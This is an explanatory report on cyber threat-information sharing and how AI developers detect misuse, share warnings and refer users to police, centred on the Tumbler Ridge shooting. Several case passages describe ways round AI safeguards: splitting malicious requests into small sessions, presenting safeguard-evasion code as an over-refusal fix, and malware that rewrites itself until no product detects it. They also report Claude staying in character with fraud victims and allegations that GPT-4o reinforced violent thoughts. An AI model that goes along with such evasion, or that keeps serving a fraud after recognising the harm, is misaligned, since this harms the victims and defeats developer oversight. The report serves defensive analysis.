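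The hospital can add a record that describes the malicious software and another that links it to the fingerprint, so anyone who finds the file also learns what it does. The hospital can also withdraw the warning if it turns out to be wrong. Another hospital that finds the same file can send back a "sighting", a short record of the match. Banks get nothing similar after they file a suspicious activity report.

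A companion standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information), specifies how records are delivered. One organisation runs a server that holds collections of STIX records. Another organisation's computer logs in over an encrypted web connection and requests everything added since it last checked. If the other hospitals' computers check every five minutes, their software can block the invoice before anybody there has heard of it. Mistakes spread just as fast, so if the hospital lists the address of a web host that thousands of honest businesses share, every hospital that blocks addresses automatically will block those businesses too.

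### Catalogues of techniques

A fingerprint identifies one file. Security teams use ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the nonprofit MITRE, to describe how attackers work. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and gives each one a number. For example, T1566.001 is sending a chosen victim a malicious attachment. These numbers serve some of the same purpose as FinCEN's key terms but are more detailed. Each covers a single step of an attack, so analysts can compare two groups of hackers step by step.

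Someone still has to write a rule that detects the technique. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) sets out a method for writing such rules, with the scheduled task as one example. Windows lets users schedule a program to run at a set time, and attackers use this to restart their software after a reboot. They can create the task in several ways, so a rule that matches only one command will miss tasks created in other ways.

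In this method, the defender first looks for signs that appear however the attacker carries out the technique, then picks the signs most specific to attacks. Finally, the defender adds exceptions for harmless activity, since ordinary software updates also schedule tasks. The exceptions have to rely on details that attackers can't easily alter, because if a rule ignores every task called "Update", attackers will use that name. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that defenders sometimes have to choose between a rule that is hard to evade and one that rarely flags innocent activity.

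MITRE's equivalent for AI, ATLAS, mostly lists ways to attack AI systems, such as poisoning the data a model learns from or hiding instructions in a web page that a chatbot will read. It is less useful for describing the gang that had a chatbot write advertisements for a nonexistent flat, because the gang didn't attack the chatbot. ATT&CK has an entry for attackers who obtain AI tools, but they do this outside the victim's network, where the AI developer might see it but the victim's security team can't.

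### The pyramid of pain

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it linked to the Chinese military. The report had long appendices of indicators. David Bianco, a security analyst, complained that "almost no one is using them effectively". Defenders were discussing the list of domain names but paying little attention to the data on more than 40 of the group's tools.

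Bianco explained the problem in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) by ranking indicators by how much trouble blocking them causes an attacker. The table starts at the bottom of his pyramid, and its last column applies his idea to AI misuse.

| Indicator | What the attacker must do to change it | Possible equivalent in AI misuse |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Change one bit of the file | The exact text of a prompt |
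| Internet address | Almost nothing | The address a user logs in from |
| Domain name | Register a new one and wait up to a day or two | The email address or payment card behind an account |
| Traces left on networks and computers | Find out what gave the tool away and fix it | Odd wording that a scammer's script puts in every request |
| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it | The script that passes victims' messages to a chatbot |
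| Habits of working | Learn a new way to carry out the attack | Asking for a deposit before anyone has seen the flat |

The lower rows of the pyramid are the easiest to put in a STIX record because they need only an exact match. Bianco called fingerprints the most accurate indicators available but said they may often not be worth tracking. An attacker's habits are more worth tracking but harder to match automatically. STIX can describe them, but a sentence such as "asks for a deposit before a viewing" won't block anything until someone turns it into a rule.

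AI has probably made the middle rows of the pyramid less useful. Bianco considered it a big victory to make an attacker give up a tool, because the attacker then had to spend time finding or building a replacement and learning to use it. A hacker with a good coding model may now be able to do that in an afternoon. The top of the pyramid should hold up better, for the same reason as FinCEN's red flags about account activity.

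For AI developers, a list of banned accounts and addresses would therefore catch careless users but miss anyone who opens a new account. A shared description of the deposit scam would stay useful much longer, but it would also fit many honest letting agents, so the base-rate problem would apply again. Sharing email addresses or payment card details would also expose personal information, which a malicious file's fingerprint doesn't contain, and the owner may be a victim of identity theft.

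### Automated Indicator Sharing

In 2016, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, used these standards to create Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free and voluntary national system. Participants agree to the terms in writing, set up a computer that connects to CISA's server, and link that computer to their own security equipment.

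CISA distributes the records through three collections: one for federal agencies, one open to all participants, and one for outside organisations that sign a further agreement. Contributing companies can stop CISA from passing their names to other agencies.

The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. They cover both indicators and defensive measures (suggested ways to block a threat).

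| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The inspector general reported in a September 2024 audit that sharing through AIS fell 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, for two main reasons. A federal agency, which the audit did not name, had stopped contributing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

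According to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, CISA stopped promoting its threat-sharing service, AIS, in May 2022 without explanation, in what was described as a pause. At least one major organisation found out about the service only through its own research. CISA also stopped work on a guide to promoting AIS, partly because its contact details for participants were wrong. The auditors tried many times to interview senior managers about these decisions but were unable to.

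Between 2021 and 2022 the total fell by 9.08 million, and the federal collection alone fell by 9.07 million, so the loss of one agency accounts for nearly all of that drop. Recruitment matters more for the number of participants, but the pause in recruitment can't be the main cause of that decline either, because half of the participants had already left by the end of 2021.

CISA accepted the audit's recommendations and said an independent evaluation of AIS was under way and would produce its own recommendations by 31 July 2025. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general replied that CISA had not mentioned performance metrics. CISA also couldn't say what AIS had cost, as it had no detailed breakdown of the $31 million it spent on information sharing in 2021 or the $35 million it spent in 2022.

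Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined in March and added more than 4 million records to each of two collections. Its records made up 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one. Without them, the total would have been between 1.4 million and 2.3 million. If the company sent the same records to both collections, the table includes them twice.

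None of these totals measures whether AIS stopped any attacks. An earlier audit, DHS OIG (2022), found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, as volume was reaching its peak. For the 2025 review, the auditors asked 135 participants for their views and got 10 replies, none from a federal agency. Those the auditors interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who had stopped looking at it probably didn't reply.

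CISA has changed its view of what users need. In *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity*, it wrote that speed was the priority when AIS began, but that security staff now "value context, precision, and tailored insights over volume and velocity alone". It planned to combine its threat-data services as Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services. HigherGov's procurement listing, *Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services (TIES) Cybersecurity Threat Intelligence (CTI) Platform*, forecast a contract of $50 million to $100 million, to be awarded around April 2026.

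AIS still appears to be operating. CISA told the inspector general in September 2025 that it had no immediate plans to close the service, which cost about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. CISA promised to finish weighing the costs and benefits by 30 June 2026 but does not appear to have published the result.

### Why small groups share more

Companies also exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), membership bodies that usually serve one industry, such as banking, health care or electricity. Industries began setting them up in the late 1990s, after a presidential directive encouraged them to. A member sends a report to the centre's analysts, who can remove the member's name, add what they know from other reports and pass it on.

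Companies lost their legal protection for sharing threat data in late 2025. Errol Weiss, security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's threat-sharing centre, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among members, which had been growing steadily for years, according to Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January*. But *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that he found companies less willing to share with the federal government. Both observations come from one man's account of his own organisation.

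Hospitals have more reason to share attack reports with each other than through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). A hospital that reports an attack is admitting that somebody got in. In a group of hospitals, it knows who will read the report and can mark it as confidential. It has probably also received warnings from the other members, who would notice if it never sent any. With AIS, it sends its records to strangers and government agencies, possibly including its own regulator, and hears little back. Other hospitals are also more likely to use the warning, because a gang that has written a convincing invoice for one hospital will probably try it on the next.

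The drawback is that small groups leave people out. A centre for any one industry would see only part of the flat scam. The proposed centre for AI developers would have the same gap unless banks and platforms could join.

### The law behind the sharing

The protection that companies lost in 2025 comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, confusingly also called CISA. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the Act lets private companies share information about cyber threats with each other and with the federal government. Companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust claims, and the public can't obtain the information through federal or state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat.

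The Act does not mention AI. Its definition of a threat indicator covers threats to computer systems and weaknesses in them, so malicious code a hacker wrote with a chatbot should qualify. The advertisement for the nonexistent flat probably does not, because the gang did not hack anyone. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He still wants Congress to add terms such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

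Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and since that ran out it has passed only short extensions:

- The Act expired on 30 September 2025, during a government shutdown. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026.
- It lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, which *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says was retroactive to the original expiry date.
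- A stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December.

The retroactive extension should protect companies that shared during the gaps, but their lawyers could not have counted on it at the time. CNAS found that sharing slowed during the first lapse but did not collapse, and that companies involved lawyers more often before sharing. Federal agencies also seemed to be sharing less information, though the shutdown could explain that. Daniel hadn't seen "too much change", but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share.

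The protections alone do not seem to be enough to make companies share. AIS lost half of its participants between 2020 and 2021, when the Act was in force and years from expiring.

Both parties support a long extension. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who wants any long-term renewal to ban government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech. In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders depend on fast sharing (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the bill included the extension and the Senate version did not.

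On 7 December, four days before the Act was due to expire, the White House told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). The next day, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and briefly extend the Act again (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat who co-sponsored a ten-year renewal, is expected to take over Paul's committee in January.

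## What signs of misuse do AI developers see, and whom do they tell?

AI developers often see a crime while the user is still preparing it, because the user asks the model to write the scam messages, malicious code or fake news. They see little of what happens afterwards. When they find misuse, they close the accounts and warn the companies and authorities they choose. American law requires them to report child abuse material but generally lets them decide whether to report other misuse.

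Most of what the public knows about this comes from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they found and stopped. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one such report in 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, on cases it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and says they are not typical. The cases therefore don't show how often the same signs appear among honest users, or how many accounts the company closed by mistake.

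### How developers find cases

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of cases: detection software, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. Anthropic itself found seven of the nine influence operations in the September report. It learned of the other two through tips, one from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner and one from OpenAI.

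Some users reveal what they are doing or who they are, and such admissions have few innocent explanations. Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian propaganda officials hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), but then named their institutions and job titles in the chat.

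More careful users split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he spread the job over many small sessions. A Russian purchasing manager who was evading European trade controls mostly asked for price quotes and tender documents, which are routine requests in that job.

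Account details can help identify misuse when the content of conversations does not. Anthropic looks for throwaway email addresses, VPNs and internet connections that banned accounts have used. But these signs are more useful for finding people who break its rules on location than people who are dangerous. The company does not offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and many people there who bypass the restriction want it for ordinary work. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them civilian science.

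### Fraud: dating apps and a scam compound

A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people users chatted with. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 real users. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per user. Users bought coins to keep talking. The studio also recruited real people, about one for every three personas, to reassure doubtful users on video calls.

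No single conversation revealed the fraud. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character.

The studio's technical work revealed much more. Its documents described a feature that ran only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and the studio varied the names in its code so that the app stores would not link its apps to each other. The studio also reached Claude through Chinese resellers, who sell access from large pools of accounts. Anthropic does not say which of these signs it noticed first.

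Anthropic closed the accounts and gave Apple and Google the publisher identities behind the apps. It also told the other AI developers whose models the studio had used, for example to make profile pictures. It published the studio's domains, an internet address, two app identifiers and ten brand names. A phone company could block the domains the same day. A bank could search card payments for the brand names, although "Haven" and "Luma" would also match many legitimate businesses. Anthropic doesn't mention telling any bank or payment processor, even though the apps could send payments through outside processors.

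OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned after a lead from WhatsApp. The accounts very probably belonged to scammers in Cambodia. They posed as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling sites and police officers, and their own messages suggest they contacted hundreds of people. OpenAI shared indicators privately with industry partners and authorities, but the paper doesn't list them.

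The public description is still useful to a bank because it includes details that could become red flags. Victims paid activation fees, invented fines or deposits to unlock winnings, then sent the scammer a screenshot of the transfer.

The same accounts contained signs of human trafficking. Some users wrote advertisements for "chatter" jobs that offered flights and accommodation. The study of Lithuanian job advertisements found that offers of accommodation are almost worthless as a red flag on their own. But OpenAI also saw records of workers' debts and fines, and conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts, which a platform that carried only the advertisements would not have seen.

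### Hacking: malware that rewrites itself

Anthropic linked one group of hackers to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents registered domains, sent phishing emails and watched for recipients who fell for them. Other agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. If so, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until no product detected it.

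In David Bianco's pyramid of pain, a detected tool costs the attacker time to replace. This group had automated the replacement.

Anthropic does not say what first exposed the hackers, but it could see them build the tools and run commands on victims' computers. It cut off their access and published the names of their malware and technical indicators. It says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not name them.

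Anthropic also said the hackers broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, redirected guests' traffic to their own servers and tried to trick the guests into installing malware. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026, so outsiders can check part of Anthropic's account against that of a company that saw the attacks from the victims' side.

### Influence: seventy newspapers with one owner

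An account that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. The articles' politics varied with the audience, which suggests the agency was working for paying clients.

Anthropic could read the prompts, but much of the evidence was public. The agency had registered the domains within a ten-week period, and all the sites shared one hosting setup. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. These signs have nothing to do with AI, and a social media company could have found them without reading any prompts.

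Anthropic banned the agency and published a sample of the sites, their matching accounts on X and the identifier of the shared hosting. The identifier is the most useful of these because it links every site to one operator, including any missing from the sample. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience. But the report covers accounts closed from December 2025 onwards, so the agency's account seems to have stayed open for at least eleven weeks after the articles about Congo.

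Looking for AI-written text would have been a poor way to detect a Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. The operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of its output themselves. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as faking leaked documents.

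### The user who comes back

A developer can close an account but can't stop its owner from opening another with the same company or a rival. In May 2026, Anthropic blocked a request for help with research that would make a virus more transmissible. It traced the request to a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude is not available. Anthropic does not claim the scientists meant harm. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told government authorities and the affected AI developers.

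The operator returned within days. Within weeks he was using new subscriptions under new identities, and he had changed the software to send biology questions to models that were more likely to answer them. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because he had described it as a fix for a model that refused too often.

Using several models at once is common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that a growing number of the people the company banned seemed to do so. A user can also switch to a model running on their own hardware. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to write software for attacking air defences, with targets in Taiwan, had a second model running on an internal network. If he could finish the work with that model, banning him from Claude only delayed it.

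Some attackers use stolen access instead of opening their own accounts. Hackers linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the owner's expense. They used one stolen key to run attacks for about three weeks, and the attacks appeared to the developer to come from the key's owner. If developers simply exchanged lists of banned customers, they could blacklist the victim of a theft, much as police investigated the innocent owner of a hacked account after a CyberTipline report.

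Developers might do better to share signs that identify resellers. The dating studio, the biology platform and several Chinese AI companies all reached Claude through reseller networks. One warning about a reseller's servers could cover many abusive users without naming any of them, but blocking those servers would also cut off the reseller's harmless customers.

### The agreement between rivals

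Developers can follow a user from one company to another by sharing tips. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. Anthropic investigated and found an account used to write political posts, in batches of exactly 50, that were meant to look like the spontaneous opinions of ordinary Kenyans. Anthropic does not say how it received the tip.

The formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws in models, including tricks that defeat their safeguards; attempts to break into models or tamper with them; and model abilities that could cause very large-scale harm. A new way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon clearly qualifies. The gang that advertised a nonexistent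 flat does not fit any of these categories, because it used a chatbot for ordinary writing.

In 2026, members began using the Forum to counter distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese AI companies of doing this covertly since February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another pool.

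One of these cases shows how a single developer can miss part of the evidence. Zhipu, another Chinese company, tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. It then questioned another American developer's leading model and used an older Claude model to grade the answers, so the other developer could see the questions and Anthropic could see the grading.

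Developers lose money when a rival copies their models, so they have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against copying. When a scammer uses a chatbot, the victims and their banks lose the money. Developers may well share much more information with each other about copying than about scams.

Outsiders can't check whether the Forum's members share warnings and act on them, because the Forum does not appear to have published how many warnings members exchange, how quickly they act or how many accounts they have closed as a result. The best public evidence is an occasional acknowledgement in a threat report, such as Anthropic's credit to OpenAI.

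In 2025, independent researchers including Jennifer Wang and Kevin Klyman graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House, which included sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent overall, and the average was a little over half. The researchers could grade only what companies had made public, so a company would have received no credit for warning its rivals privately.

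Experts seem to think the present arrangements fall short. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and research. It ranked better sharing of threats and incidents second in importance among the priorities for AI security, and sixth for value for money. Some of its authors work for security companies that could profit from its advice, though they do not list sharing among the recommendations closest to their own products.

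### A sharing centre that has yet to appear

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security and modelled on those for banks and hospitals. There is no public sign that the department has opened it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, still recommended that the department establish one so that developers and national security agencies could exchange intelligence.

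Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly about people who secretly tamper with AI models, such as a foreign spy who plants a hidden weakness in one. The Action Plan also said the centre would deal with threats to AI security. Such a centre would help a developer whose model someone was trying to steal, but it would help much less against a scammer who uses a model without tampering with it, unless the department gave it a wider remit.

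### What the law makes developers report

Three recent laws require developers of the most capable models to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

| Law | What the developer must report | To whom, and how fast |
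|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage); deaths or injuries after a theft of the model or a loss of control over it; a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an authority such as the police within 24 hours if the incident puts lives in imminent danger |
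| New York RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A bank has to report a customer it suspects, even if it can't name a crime. These laws instead require a developer to report something that went wrong with its own model, usually after someone has been harmed. New York's RAISE Act sends reports to the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and knows how suspicion-based reporting works, but the act doesn't require developers to file that kind of report.

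None of the cases above would clearly have triggered a report under the American laws. The Cambodian scammers took thousands of dollars from some victims, far less than $1 billion. California counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people chose the targets for the Russian hackers. The European definition is wider because it includes harm a system causes indirectly. A murder a user planned with a chatbot might qualify, but only after the victim had died. A developer that reads the plan beforehand has to decide for itself whether to call the police.

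From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incident reports it receives, with the companies' names removed. The summary will cover model failures, but nobody has to count the users whom developers ban for fraud or the warnings developers send about those users.

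## When should a chatbot company call the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to tell the police about a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who was writing about gun violence in ChatGPT. OpenAI's software had flagged the account, and staff considered closing it and making a referral, which is a company's voluntary report of a user to the police or another authority. No Canadian statute required a report.

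According to Giansante's article for a Canadian internet-law clinic, *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, some OpenAI employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only if it saw signs of "credible and imminent planning". It decided that the messages did not meet this standard, closed the account for breaking its rules and told nobody outside the company.

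On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. The attack injured another 27 people.

OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account only after the shooting. When the police named the shooter, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for spotting returning banned users had missed. Closing the first account had therefore made her harder for OpenAI to watch.

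### What OpenAI admits and what the lawsuits allege

OpenAI's vice president of global policy acknowledged in a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February that the company had detected, reviewed and closed the account but made no referral (O'Leary, 2026). In April the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco that month. In September, students, staff and other survivors of the attack filed 30 more, and on 21 September the province of British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman. The province wants the company to repay the disaster's public costs and a court to order changes in how OpenAI handles violent conversations.

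Jung Ho-sun (2026), a South Korean lawyer, divides the plaintiffs' claims into two groups. The first concerns OpenAI not calling the police. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended doing so and that executives chose only to close the account. OpenAI denies that particular executives took part in the decision. In the second group, the plaintiffs claim that GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, was a defective product that accepted and reinforced the user's violent thoughts when it should have discouraged them.

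Nobody has proved in court how specific the messages were, who made the decision or whether a referral would have stopped the attack. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without it, outsiders can't judge whether the employees who wanted to call the police were plainly right or made a good guess.

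The province claims in its suit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That is possible, but only if the call had led the police to do something that still mattered eight months later, such as removing guns from the home.

Jung also points out that OpenAI wrote its own threshold. Following it does not prove that the company took reasonable care, because a court may decide that the threshold was too high.

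### Requiring every sign or weighing them together

O'Leary told the government that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for police referrals "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. Reviewers now consider that a user may be about to commit violence even without mentioning a target, means or timing. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it closed in June 2025 to the police.

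She did not publish either set of criteria, but her explanation implies that reviewers used to look for all three details or something close to them. A rule that required all three would miss most attackers. Suppose that 70 percent of people planning an attack tell the chatbot whom they will attack, 60 percent say how and 30 percent say when. If these were independent, about 13 percent would mention all three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3). In practice, someone who reveals one detail is more likely to reveal the others, so the share would be higher, but it could not exceed the 30 percent who say when.

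If reviewers weigh the signs together instead, strong evidence of one kind can make up for a missing detail. Four invented users show how the results differ.

| User | Every sign required | Signs weighed together |
|---|---|---|
| Names a school, a rifle and next Monday | Refer | Refer |
| Writes for weeks about shooting people at a former school and mentions guns at home, but gives no date | Don't refer, and miss a real danger | Refer |
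| Fantasises about killing a former boss and owns a hunting rifle, but would never do it | Don't refer | May refer an innocent person |
| Drafts a thriller in which a character names a school, a rifle and a date | May refer an innocent person | Don't refer, because the other chapters show that it is fiction |

A strict rule mostly errs by missing dangerous people, while weighing the evidence mostly errs by reporting harmless ones. Weighing can also prevent some false alarms, as with the novelist, because reviewers count evidence of innocence too. But it depends on judgement, and two reviewers may disagree about the man with the hunting rifle. People like him vastly outnumber real attackers, so a slightly looser standard could produce many more false alarms.

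O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now refer the account is therefore less informative than it sounds. She wrote it knowing what the user had gone on to do, and any company can loosen a rule until it catches one known case. She did not say how many of the other accounts OpenAI closed in June 2025 would also go to the police under the new criteria, which we would need to know to judge the drawbacks of the change.

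OpenAI changed its criteria "several months" before 26 February, and so before the shooting. It could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already closed for violence, and by O'Leary's own account that would have led it to refer this one. She did not mention any such review. The company did not answer when journalists asked exactly when the criteria changed, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, so we can't tell how much time it had to review those accounts before the shooting.

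OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Software flags an account, and a trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass more serious cases to investigators, who assess them against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

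That standard sounds much like the old one. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, OpenAI had earlier said reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. The shooting came about eight months after OpenAI closed the account, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense. Either OpenAI now reads "imminent" very loosely, or the messages were more alarming than the public knows.

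### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and said they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, name the countries involved, or say how many referrals led to an arrest or turned out to be baseless.

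With 1.2 billion weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every six million people. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter. But those reports are compulsory, and a violent message, unlike an abuse image, usually isn't evidence of a crime in itself.

The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in that half-year. The two figures cover different periods, but OpenAI seems to contact the police about urgent dangers much more often than the police contact OpenAI.

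The public knows a little about three individual cases. No court appears to have reached a verdict in any of them.

| Case | Who made the referral | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers | OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry | He spent 54 days in custody and left on 13 August with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt. |
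| A cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida | OpenAI, which cited the case as an example of its referrals | None reported |
| A woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, accused of telling Claude she planned to "shoot up" a sheriff's office | Anthropic told the local police after an employee read her chats | She faces a felony charge of making a written threat |

OpenAI supported its claim about the third quarter with the two cases it had referred. But if the farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, the police arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could show whether he was writing fiction with ChatGPT or whether the chatbot had pushed the conversation towards violence. A court would want to read them, as would a police officer assessing the danger.

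The Bonita Springs case is hard to count as a foiled attack. The sheriff said the woman admitted using Claude like a "diary" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). The charge concerns what she wrote, so prosecutors may not have to show that she meant to carry it out. If companies counted arrests as successes, they would include people whose only known act was typing something frightening that they thought nobody would read.

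OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country or the number of accounts it closes. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which the police found a real danger. OpenAI can publish that only if the police tell it the outcomes, which they rarely do for banks or online platforms.

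### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. As drafted in Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), it would not oblige a chatbot company to report anyone to the police. It would do the following:

- A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, must issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP, what information they should send and how.
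- Large chatbot services, and smaller ones that the government considers a significant risk, must file a digital safety plan. The plan must describe the company's criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human on the other end. The same applies to suicide and self-harm.

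Companies must publish their plans but leave out personal information, the circumstances of each notification, and anything else about a notification that could harm an investigation. The public would therefore see how many times a company called the police but not why.

Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could comply by saying so. A company that ignored the guidelines would apparently break no rule, though regulators could fine it for failing to file a plan. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum regulatory penalty at C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* also interprets the bill as requiring companies to disclose policies and statistics, but not to report users.

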